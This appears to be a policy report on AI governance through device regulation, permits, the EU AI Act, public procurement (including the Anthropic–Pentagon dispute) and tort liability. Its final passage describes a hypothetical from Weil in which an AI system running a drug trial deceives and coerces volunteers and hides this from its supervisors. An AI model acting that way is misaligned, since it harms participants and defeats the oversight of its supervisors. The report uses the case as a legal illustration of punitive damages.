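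The gap is weaker support for demanding more evidence in advance than it appears, because most of it disappears once the researchers account for other differences between devices. They estimate that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap heavily. Manufacturers also recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software, so many of the recalls may have had little to do with AI.

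None of these studies measures how much the FDA constrains AI, because they leave out products that companies abandoned to avoid a harder review. They also leave out patients who would have benefited from a device that arrived late. Golshani, a radiologist, makes the point that delaying something useful also has a downside in GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026).

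### Cruise, Waymo and the power to withdraw a permit

A state that can withdraw a licence has power over a product already in use. In August 2023, California allowed General Motors' subsidiary Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver there struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

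Three weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It called the cars unsafe and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging, which Cruise denied. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors ended funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and expanded. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas.

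Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind. They compare four companies. Waymo was cautious and had the best safety record, while Cruise was more aggressive and did worse. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla has also been aggressive, and when the essay appeared it faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny but had suffered no clear commercial harm. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety helped cause commercial success, though they describe the role of regulation as "small but helpful".

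Cruise and Waymo operated under the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain why Cruise failed and Waymo grew. The companies differed in how safely their cars drove and, if the regulator was right, in how candid they were. The permit system turned those differences into a commercial disadvantage for Cruise, which could not carry passengers without a driver in its most important city while Waymo could.

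But other explanations also fit. The suspension applied only in California, and Cruise chose to stop operating in other states, probably to protect its damaged reputation. General Motors attributed its withdrawal to the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. It had already spent billions on Cruise and might have withdrawn even without the suspension. Four companies are also too few to separate the effect of safety from that of funding or technical skill.

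Tesla launched a ride service in 2025 under different rules in Texas and California. In Austin, Texas, its cars had nobody in the driver's seat, though an employee rode along as a monitor. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla had no driverless permit, it kept a person behind the wheel. The cars were much the same in both places, so California's permit rule very probably changed how Tesla used them.

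Permits affected which robotaxi company grew and how its cars operated, but they didn't stop driverless cars from spreading. This evidence therefore doesn't show that regulation decided the robotaxi market.

### Why a feed is harder to govern than a car

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts self-driving cars with social media, where regulation has done much less. The algorithms that choose what users see in their feeds are also a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills. TikTok's success made matters worse by pushing its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendations, and regulators were slow to act.

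One reason for the difference is that people can easily attribute a crash to a vehicle. Investigators know which car dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco and when and where it happened, and cameras recorded it. If a teenager becomes depressed after two years of scrolling, nobody can know what would have happened without the feed. Researchers can compare groups of teenagers, but their results remain contested. A regulator who wanted to act against the feed would have no crash report and usually no permit to suspend.

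The other reason is that societies have had more than a century to develop standards for transport safety. In the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety to be the manufacturer's responsibility. This suggests that institutions help make harm attributable. Number plates, police reports and accident databases, for example, make it easier to connect a death to a particular car. The essay therefore recommends gathering evidence in new areas of AI before the harm is obvious.

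Stroke software, insulin-dosing programs and warehouse robots are like cars in that their mistakes affect identifiable people at identifiable times. The same is true of a hospital's triage agent if someone keeps the logs. Companion chatbots and AI news summaries are more like feeds, because any harm is likely to build up gradually and be hard to separate from everything else in a person's life.

Hiring and lending tools fall in between. A rejected applicant can't tell whether the software was at fault, but an auditor with thousands of applications can check whether it treats similar people differently. Chatbot conversations also leave transcripts, which can be much better evidence than a record of what someone scrolled past. Families have used these transcripts in lawsuits over suicides.

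### A chatbot that nobody sells as a doctor

OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. The company says its health features are not for diagnosis or treatment. Because the FDA regulates software mainly by its intended use, someone can describe chest pain or suicidal thoughts to a general chatbot and get advice from a product that never went through device review.

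Companies that do sell AI for medical care face more oversight. UpDoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had cleared its software, which the company calls the first cleared software device to use patient-facing large language models. The software can adjust a diabetic patient's insulin within limits a doctor has approved. However, Mesko reports that as of September the FDA had authorised no device based on a large language model, so UpDoc's claim to be first should be treated with some caution.

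Limbic's AI voice agent holds scheduled telephone sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Licensed clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over. Limbic planned to begin offering the service in August 2026 through an FDA pilot called TEMPO. According to Mondaq's *TEMPO Pilot Enrollment Begins* (2026), the pilot lets selected manufacturers supply certain devices before the FDA authorises them, on condition that they collect data from real use and later apply for authorisation in the normal way. The FDA plans to admit about 40 manufacturers. The first was Dexcom, with a glucose-monitoring programme, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA selects 1st digital health device pilot participant* (2026).

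A supervised AI therapist therefore needed special permission to treat depressed patients, while a general chatbot needed none to discuss depression with them unsupervised.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, outlining an approach in which scrutiny would depend on how serious a device's clinical role is and how independently it acts. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposed "competency assessment" modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The agency is also considering accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This would extend the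 logic of TEMPO, and some patients would use products whose risks the regulator knows less about.

According to the paper, a long conversation with a medical chatbot can drift from giving information to telling the patient what to do, and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the advice any less directive. Both problems apply to any medical chatbot, but the paper is neither guidance nor policy, and it concerns products that count as medical devices. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that the FDA had received hundreds of comments.

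If the FDA extended this reasoning to general chatbots, it would have to decide when a conversation becomes medical care. A high threshold would change little, while a low one could require clearance for almost every chatbot and take answers away from people who have no doctor to ask.

Lawmakers can also regulate the service instead of the device. In August 2025, Illinois reserved therapy for licensed professionals, who may use AI for supporting tasks but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000. The law clearly covers a company that advertises an AI therapist, but it is much harder to apply to a general chatbot that someone happens to confide in.

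China has tried to regulate how a product behaves. Its rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The government's December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over when a user talked about suicide. Rules of this kind can apply even if the company never called its product a therapist. But to follow them, a company has to monitor private conversations for signs of distress, which seriously reduces privacy anywhere, particularly in a country where the state has wide powers to demand records.

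### Europe's postponed duties

The EU AI Act also regulates by use, across many more sectors. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works, make human oversight possible and monitor it after sale (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). Organisations that use the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them.

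The duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and emergency triage, and in August 2027 for AI built into certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys and lifts. Regulation 2026/1744 later moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready.

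The delay could still have effects after it ends, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private hospital that installed a triage agent before December 2027 and did not change its design might therefore avoid the duties for years.

The postponement did not cover general-purpose models. Their providers have had to document them since August 2025, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Withdrawal would affect every product built on the model, so this power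 comes much closer to limiting development than device clearance does.

These powers are too new for anyone to know whether the Commission will use them firmly. Prabhakar and colleagues compare only the written AI policies of seven countries and the EU, and they warn that their framework does not estimate whether enforcement succeeds.

### State laws aimed at developers

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and many of the binding rules on particular uses come from the states. A few states have also passed laws on "frontier" developers, the companies that build the most capable models, though some in the industry want Congress to override these laws.

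California's law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations, while California's is $1 million per violation. Illinois also has a law on frontier developers, separate from its restrictions on AI therapy.

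These laws address developers' internal use of their own models, which device regulators never see, but they don't set rules on where a hospital, school or employer may use AI. California requires the largest developers to send state emergency officials regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The officials depend on the developer's own account, and the law gives them no power to refuse permission for it.

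## Procurement: conditions attached to public purchases of AI

Public buyers can refuse an AI company's product, a power that California's emergency officials lack. A city, a public hospital or an army can often impose conditions without a new law, because the supplier agrees to them by signing the contract.

### From the requirement to the right to cancel

Suppose the hospital with the triage agent is publicly owned. Before approaching any supplier, its staff write a requirement that states what the agent is for, which patients it will rank, and how many critical illnesses it may miss. Anything they leave out becomes expensive to add once a supplier has set its price.

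The hospital then issues a tender, an invitation to suppliers to bid, which explains how it will score the bids. If most of the points are for price, the hospital will tend to get the cheapest agent that meets the minimum standard. It could also ask every bidder to run its agent on the same set of old patient records, which would reveal much more than a sales presentation.

A bidder's promises are easiest to enforce if the hospital writes them into the contract. A clause requiring the agent to be "fair" is too vague to enforce easily. A more useful clause might require quarterly error reports, or the hospital's consent before the supplier changes the underlying model. A right of consent would have helped the Australian infrastructure operators whose suppliers switched on AI features in software the operators had already approved.

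Once the agent is running, someone at the hospital has to read the reports and check them against what nurses see. If the agent falls short, the hospital can withhold payment, demand a repair or cancel. But the threat to cancel is credible only if the hospital can manage without the agent. If only the supplier can read the stored data, or the nurses no longer remember how to triage, cancelling may be more dangerous than keeping the agent, a problem buyers call "lock-in".

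### How one buyer's terms reach other customers

It is often cheaper for suppliers to sell one product than to maintain two. If a national government requires a log of every decision, a supplier only has to build that feature once and can then offer it to all its customers. Smaller buyers can also copy a large buyer's clauses, and main contractors pass some terms down to their subcontractors.

The best evidence that purchasing terms spread comes from outside AI. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a standard for green construction. Private developers in those cities, who were not bound by the rules, also used LEED more than developers in comparable cities did, and more local building professionals had trained in it. The cities' orders had apparently made the training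 worthwhile, and people who had trained could then sell their skills to private clients. Cities that adopt such rules may also have more environmentally minded residents, and careful comparison makes this explanation less likely but cannot rule it out.

The effects of purchasing terms can also outlast the contract. Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) studied American employers whose federal contracts obliged them to make efforts to recruit minority workers. The Black share of their workforce rose after they became contractors and kept rising after they stopped being contractors. Miller argues that the rise continued partly because the employers had improved how they screened applicants.

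In both cases, the buyer's terms led firms to invest in something they could reuse. Test procedures and logging tools can also be reused, so they might spread in the same way. Limits on use are less likely to spread, because a company can easily vary them from customer to customer. AI companies can also build separate versions for governments, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and a condition that applies only to the government version needn't affect anyone else.

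### The federal purchasing memoranda

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI, M-25-21 on how US federal agencies use it and M-25-22 on how they buy it. The White House presented them as a way to cut bureaucracy and speed up adoption as well as protect privacy and civil rights.

OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) summarises the terms agencies must put in their contracts. These include performance monitoring and regular risk assessments, with minimum risk management practices for "high-impact" AI. Vendors may not use non-public government data to train models they offer to the public. Contracts must protect the government against lock-in. The memorandum applies to purchases agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025. It exempts national security systems and AI that a contractor uses only incidentally.

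A third memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It requires large language models to answer factual questions truthfully and to serve as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Vendors must give agencies enough documentation to assess how they manage risks, including a list of inappropriate uses and a summary "card" on the model, the system or its data. They must also give users a way to report answers that break the rules.

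The main criticism is that vendors largely assess themselves (Hickok, 2026, *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*). OMB set no minimum level of detail for the documents and accepts vendors' own benchmark scores. Users' complaints usually go to the vendor, which decides whether to act. Agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most major AI companies already had contracts. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has long pressed OMB for independent evaluation and public registers of the AI that agencies buy.

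M-25-22 requires independent evaluation, and M-26-04 supplements it, so the requirement arguably still covers language models. Practice looks weaker than the requirement. According to Hickok, the government has acknowledged that the models on USAi, its shared AI platform, have only the guardrails their makers provide.

Grok was an early test of the neutrality rule. Its owner, xAI, agreed in September 2025 to supply it to federal agencies for 18 months at $0.42 per agency. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation warned OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its Holocaust denial talking points and its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. When Hickok wrote in March 2026, the administration was still expanding Grok's use, including on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. If the government had cancelled a contract at that price,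 xAI would have lost almost no direct revenue, though it might have lost prestige.

Outsiders can't easily check whether agencies enforce the terms. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish their uses of AI every year. By the start of 2025 they had reported 2,133 uses, excluding military and intelligence uses. The government missed the November 2025 deadline for the next list, and by March 2026 only some agencies had published theirs.

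### A product the buyer cannot correct

A contract can also stop a buyer from fixing a product it knows is flawed. Many colleges buy "early warning systems", which predict who will drop out so that advisers can offer help. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, explain that vendors' contracts generally forbid colleges from inspecting or modifying the model. The college receives a score for each student and can change little except how it uses the score.

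Suppose a college finds that its system overrates international students' chances, so that those in trouble never appear on an adviser's list. The college can't find out why or retrain the model, but it can change the cut-off score for international students so that more of them make the list. Advisers have limited time, so other students may lose their places.

McConvey and colleagues tested six corrections of this kind on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They used a research model and simulated the limits that a vendor's contract would impose. The corrections moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the differences between groups. Two corrections used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged, so they favoured groups that were already better off. The team calls the result "fairness theatre", in which the figures on the college's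 dashboard converge while some groups face as many errors as before, or more.

The contract is only part of the explanation. When groups of students succeed at different rates, no method can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once, even if the college owns the model. Still, a college with full access could find out which inputs caused the errors, or change what the model predicts. The study shows why a buyer should negotiate the right to inspect a model, or to demand its correction, before signing. But it covers one college and a simulated contract, so it doesn't measure how often real buyers face this problem.

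### Anthropic's two refusals

The largest public dispute over AI procurement began with a supplier's limits on how its AI could be used. In July 2025, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The most detailed account of what followed is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

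Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The company's terms for military users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without human control. These limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor block a prohibited use.

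In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

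The Pentagon held that the military should decide how to use its tools, within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. That requirement, if accurately described, would worry any commander. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to it.

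On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated the company as essential to it.

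Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even unrelated business. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies began removing Claude within days.

In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers purchases for sensitive military systems, and section 4713 of title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The government normally reserves the label for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

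### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Lin heard the case on section 3252 and provisionally blocked the government's actions that month. Her final ruling, on 27 August, was largely in Anthropic's favour.

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company.

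Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In a memorandum supporting the designation, Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, he told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. Lin further ruled that the government should have given Anthropic a proper chance to respond before acting. She struck down the designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

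The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes the case. In April, the judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case, because they did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September, they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao voted with him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, Henderson had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

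*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, sets out the majority's reasoning. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority held that the provision does not require malice. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory send updates. It also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests. One involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic had since worked to fix the problem.

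The majority considered the limits themselves dangerous. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The majority excused the lack of advance notice because the Iran war had begun within days of the dispute. It agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's public statements but found "no causal connection" between them and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations.

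The courts could both be right about the statutes, because the wording differs. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government made a similar point before the September ruling. Their conclusions about retaliation are harder to reconcile, since both courts were judging the same dispute. Michael's memorandum makes it hard to accept that press criticism played no part in the government's thinking. But Anthropic's refusal was a sufficient reason to stop buying Claude, whatever the company had said in public. It is less clear whether the refusal also justified a label that prevents other companies from using Claude in their government work.

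The September ruling may affect many other suppliers. Almost any software company can send updates, so almost any could "manipulate" its product in the majority's sense. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider would become a supply chain risk by threatening to cut off service over unpaid bills. National Law Review notes that officials could now use the law not only against hostile suppliers but also against domestic ones whose limits conflict with what the government wants to do.

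On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

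Courts seldom grant petitions for rehearing, but this one has better prospects than most because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

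The section 4713 designation remains in force for now. Contractors may have to identify and report where they use Claude in government work, and stop using it there if the Pentagon tells them to. Whether these requirements also cover their general office software depends on the contract.

The exclusion has never been complete. The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model good at finding security flaws. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He described the refused uses as battlefield management and weapons development, considerably broader than the two limits in the court record.

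### Adding limits and removing them

The federal memoranda and the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause both rely on the government's power to set contract terms and refuse to buy from suppliers who reject them. Under M-25-22, the government uses that power to add safeguards such as monitoring, while the Pentagon used it to remove limits that a supplier had set. Greater purchasing power may therefore lead a government to either strengthen or weaken the constraints on AI.

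Procurement conditions have a mixed effect on how AI is used. The designation was a constraint because it prevented some uses of Claude, whereas an "any lawful use" clause permits uses that a supplier would have ruled out. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger without knowing what the military does with the models it buys instead.

There is a democratic case for the Pentagon's position. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's chief executive, and another company might insist on limits that most people would find absurd. But the case depends on the law being adequate, since an "any lawful use" clause leaves the law as the only limit. Anthropic objected that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. If so, the clause shifts the burden of limiting the government's use of AI to Congress and to the courts that can review it. The monitoring terms in M-25-22 would not necessarily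 help, because that memorandum exempts national security systems.

Purchasing conditions are also easy to reverse. M-25-22 replaced a Biden administration memorandum, M-24-18, and a later administration could replace M-25-22 without asking Congress. Procurement rules can therefore change faster than legislation, but safeguards that depend on them may not last.

### Whether rival suppliers make the power weak

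One objection is that competition leaves a public buyer with little influence, whether it wants safeguards added or limits removed. A supplier that dislikes the safeguards can sell to someone else. If a supplier refuses to remove limits, a rival will take the contract, so neither the refusal nor the government's pressure on that supplier makes much difference.

Competition weakened the effect of Anthropic's refusal. At the February meeting, Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time the government broke with Anthropic. In a leaked memorandum to staff, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed to "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor. Anthropic's limits may have kept Claude from being used for certain purposes without preventing the use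 of other models for them.

But this shows that rival suppliers strengthen the buyer. They would also strengthen a government that wanted safeguards, provided at least one capable company would accept them. xAI's price of $0.42 per agency and OpenAI's of $1 suggest that AI companies want federal business for reasons other than immediate revenue. They would probably agree to keep logs to get it. They might all refuse a more burdensome demand, such as full access to their training data, and the buyer would then have to drop it or buy nothing. Colleges that buy early warning systems seem to be in roughly this position.

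Rivals are also imperfect substitutes. If the Pentagon could have replaced Claude immediately, it would not have needed a six-month phase-out or considered compelling Anthropic to supply it. Hegseth himself praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". The government's interest in Mythos, weeks after it called Anthropic a security risk, suggests that a buyer has much less power when the supplier offers something its competitors lack.

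The effect of a purchasing condition also depends on how much the supplier needs the buyer. The $200 million agreement was small compared with the billions of dollars in lost business that Anthropic attributes to the designation, a figure no court has confirmed. Pressure on contractors would explain how a buyer could do more damage than it could by withdrawing its own spending. Even so, Anthropic had not given up its two limits by late November. It listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company with one large government customer would probably have given in.

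The designation may have had its greatest effect on companies outside the dispute. Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. An AI company considering its own limits now has to weigh the risk of a similar designation, and may leave them out.

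## Liability: making those who cause harm pay for it

Procurement conditions bind only companies that want a public contract. Liability applies more widely, because people can sue a company whose product injured them even if they never bought it. The economic argument for liability is that an AI company keeps the revenue from a risky product while strangers bear much of the risk, so the company has too little reason to be careful. If it expects to pay for the harm, it will count that harm among its costs and try to reduce it.

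### When a precaution is worth its cost

American law students learn about reasonable care from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden (B) was less than the probability of an injury (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* interprets P as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of injury.

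Suppose an AI developer can spend $2 million on extra tests before it releases a product. The tests would lower the chance of a $500 million accident from 1.5% to 0.5%. This would prevent $5 million of expected harm, which is more than the tests cost, so reasonable care requires them.

A developer that could afford to pay for the accident would run the tests under either negligence or strict liability. The tests still leave a 0.5% chance of the accident, an expected loss of $2.5 million. Under negligence, the victims bear that loss because a careful developer owes nothing. Under strict liability, the developer bears it, so it will release the product only if the expected profit covers the loss. Strict liability therefore affects whether companies release risky products as well as how carefully they test them.

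### When the company cannot pay

Now suppose the developer has only $100 million in assets. It can't lose more than that, so the tests save it just 1% of $100 million, or $1 million. They cost $2 million, so it skips them, although they would have prevented $5 million of expected harm.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell found that companies which can't pay for the harm they may cause take too little care and take on projects they should avoid. For example, an electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

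The problem is smaller under negligence, because a company that takes proper care isn't liable. A developer that skips the $2 million tests has a 1.5% chance of losing $100 million, an expected loss of $1.5 million, so it still saves money by skipping them. But if the tests lowered the chance of an accident from 3% to 2%, skipping them would mean an expected loss of $3 million, so the developer would run them. Under strict liability it would skip them in both cases, because the tests would still reduce its expected liability by only $1 million. This advantage of negligence depends on courts being able to tell whether the developer took proper care.

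The largest AI companies could pay for a $500 million accident, but a company with $100 million, such as a start-up that adapts a large model for hospitals, could not pay for it from its own assets. Some harms would exceed any company's resources. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that he understood the largest insurance policies to stop at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at $10 million, so a policy of that size would cover about 1,000 deaths.

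Governments can require companies to buy insurance, as most American states do for drivers. The premium then reflects the full $500 million, even if the company could never pay that much. If the insurer can check whether the company ran the tests, and charges less when it did, the company will run them. If the insurer can't check, the company may take less care than it would without insurance, because its own assets are no longer at risk. A government could instead require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, though Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may keep out some small firms whose activities are worth having.

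### What an injured person has to prove

If the man with chest pain dies because the hospital's triage agent ranked him too low, the applicable liability rule determines what his family must prove.

Under negligence, the family has to identify something the developer, vendor or hospital should have done. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). That helps the family only if the standards are good. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares AI cases with a car accident. A court would ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would probably examine whether the developer ran the usual tests, not whether it should have released the model at all.

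Under product liability, the family must show that the agent was defective, for example because a safer design was feasible or the warnings were inadequate. In many states, this rule combines elements of strict liability and negligence. The family may also have to persuade the court that software is a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that courts usually did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object, but a federal judge has since allowed product claims against a chatbot company to proceed.

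Geistfeld reports in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that many scholars consider it infeasible, in ordinary cases, to prove either negligence or a defect when nobody can fully explain a model's reasoning. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School proposes a partial solution in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If a model clearly fails to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, he would let the case reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This might apply, for example, to an AI agent that put a patient in obvious cardiac arrest at the back of the queue.

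Under strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, the family would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The law already applies this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger, and Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development the same way. But courts rarely add to the list of such activities, and they usually don't hold a manufacturer strictly liable on this ground once it has sold the dangerous object.

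Every rule still requires proof of causation. The man's family must show that he would probably have lived if the agent had ranked him higher. If a criminal steals someone's bank password with a chatbot's help, the victim may not know that AI was involved, and the developer could argue that it could not have foreseen the crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues think public warnings about misuse, including those from AI companies, make this argument harder to defend.

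The family also has to decide whom to sue. One company may have built the underlying model and another adapted it for triage, while the hospital chose how to use it. In most American states, according to Weil, the family could collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, which could then recover shares from the others. Elsewhere each defendant pays only its own share, so the family loses the share owed by any bankrupt defendant.

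*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), by the independent researcher Cristian Trout, draws on nuclear power to argue for a clear assignment of liability and compulsory insurance. Trout would make the developer alone liable for the gravest risks, because it can reduce them at the lowest cost. That rule would be a poor one for the triage agent, because the hospital would have less reason to keep a nurse checking the queue if only the developer had to pay.

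### Damages for catastrophes that didn't happen

Compensation can't deter a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for it or no court would be left to hear the case. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging companies for such risks earlier, through lawsuits over smaller accidents. Weil would combine strict liability and compulsory insurance with punitive damages for "near misses", accidents that are small enough to compensate but suggest that something far worse could have happened.

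In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and struggles to find volunteers. It deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, at a cost of $100,000 each. A jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. That $2 billion would be divided among the victims as punitive damages, so each would receive $20 million in addition to $100,000 in compensation.

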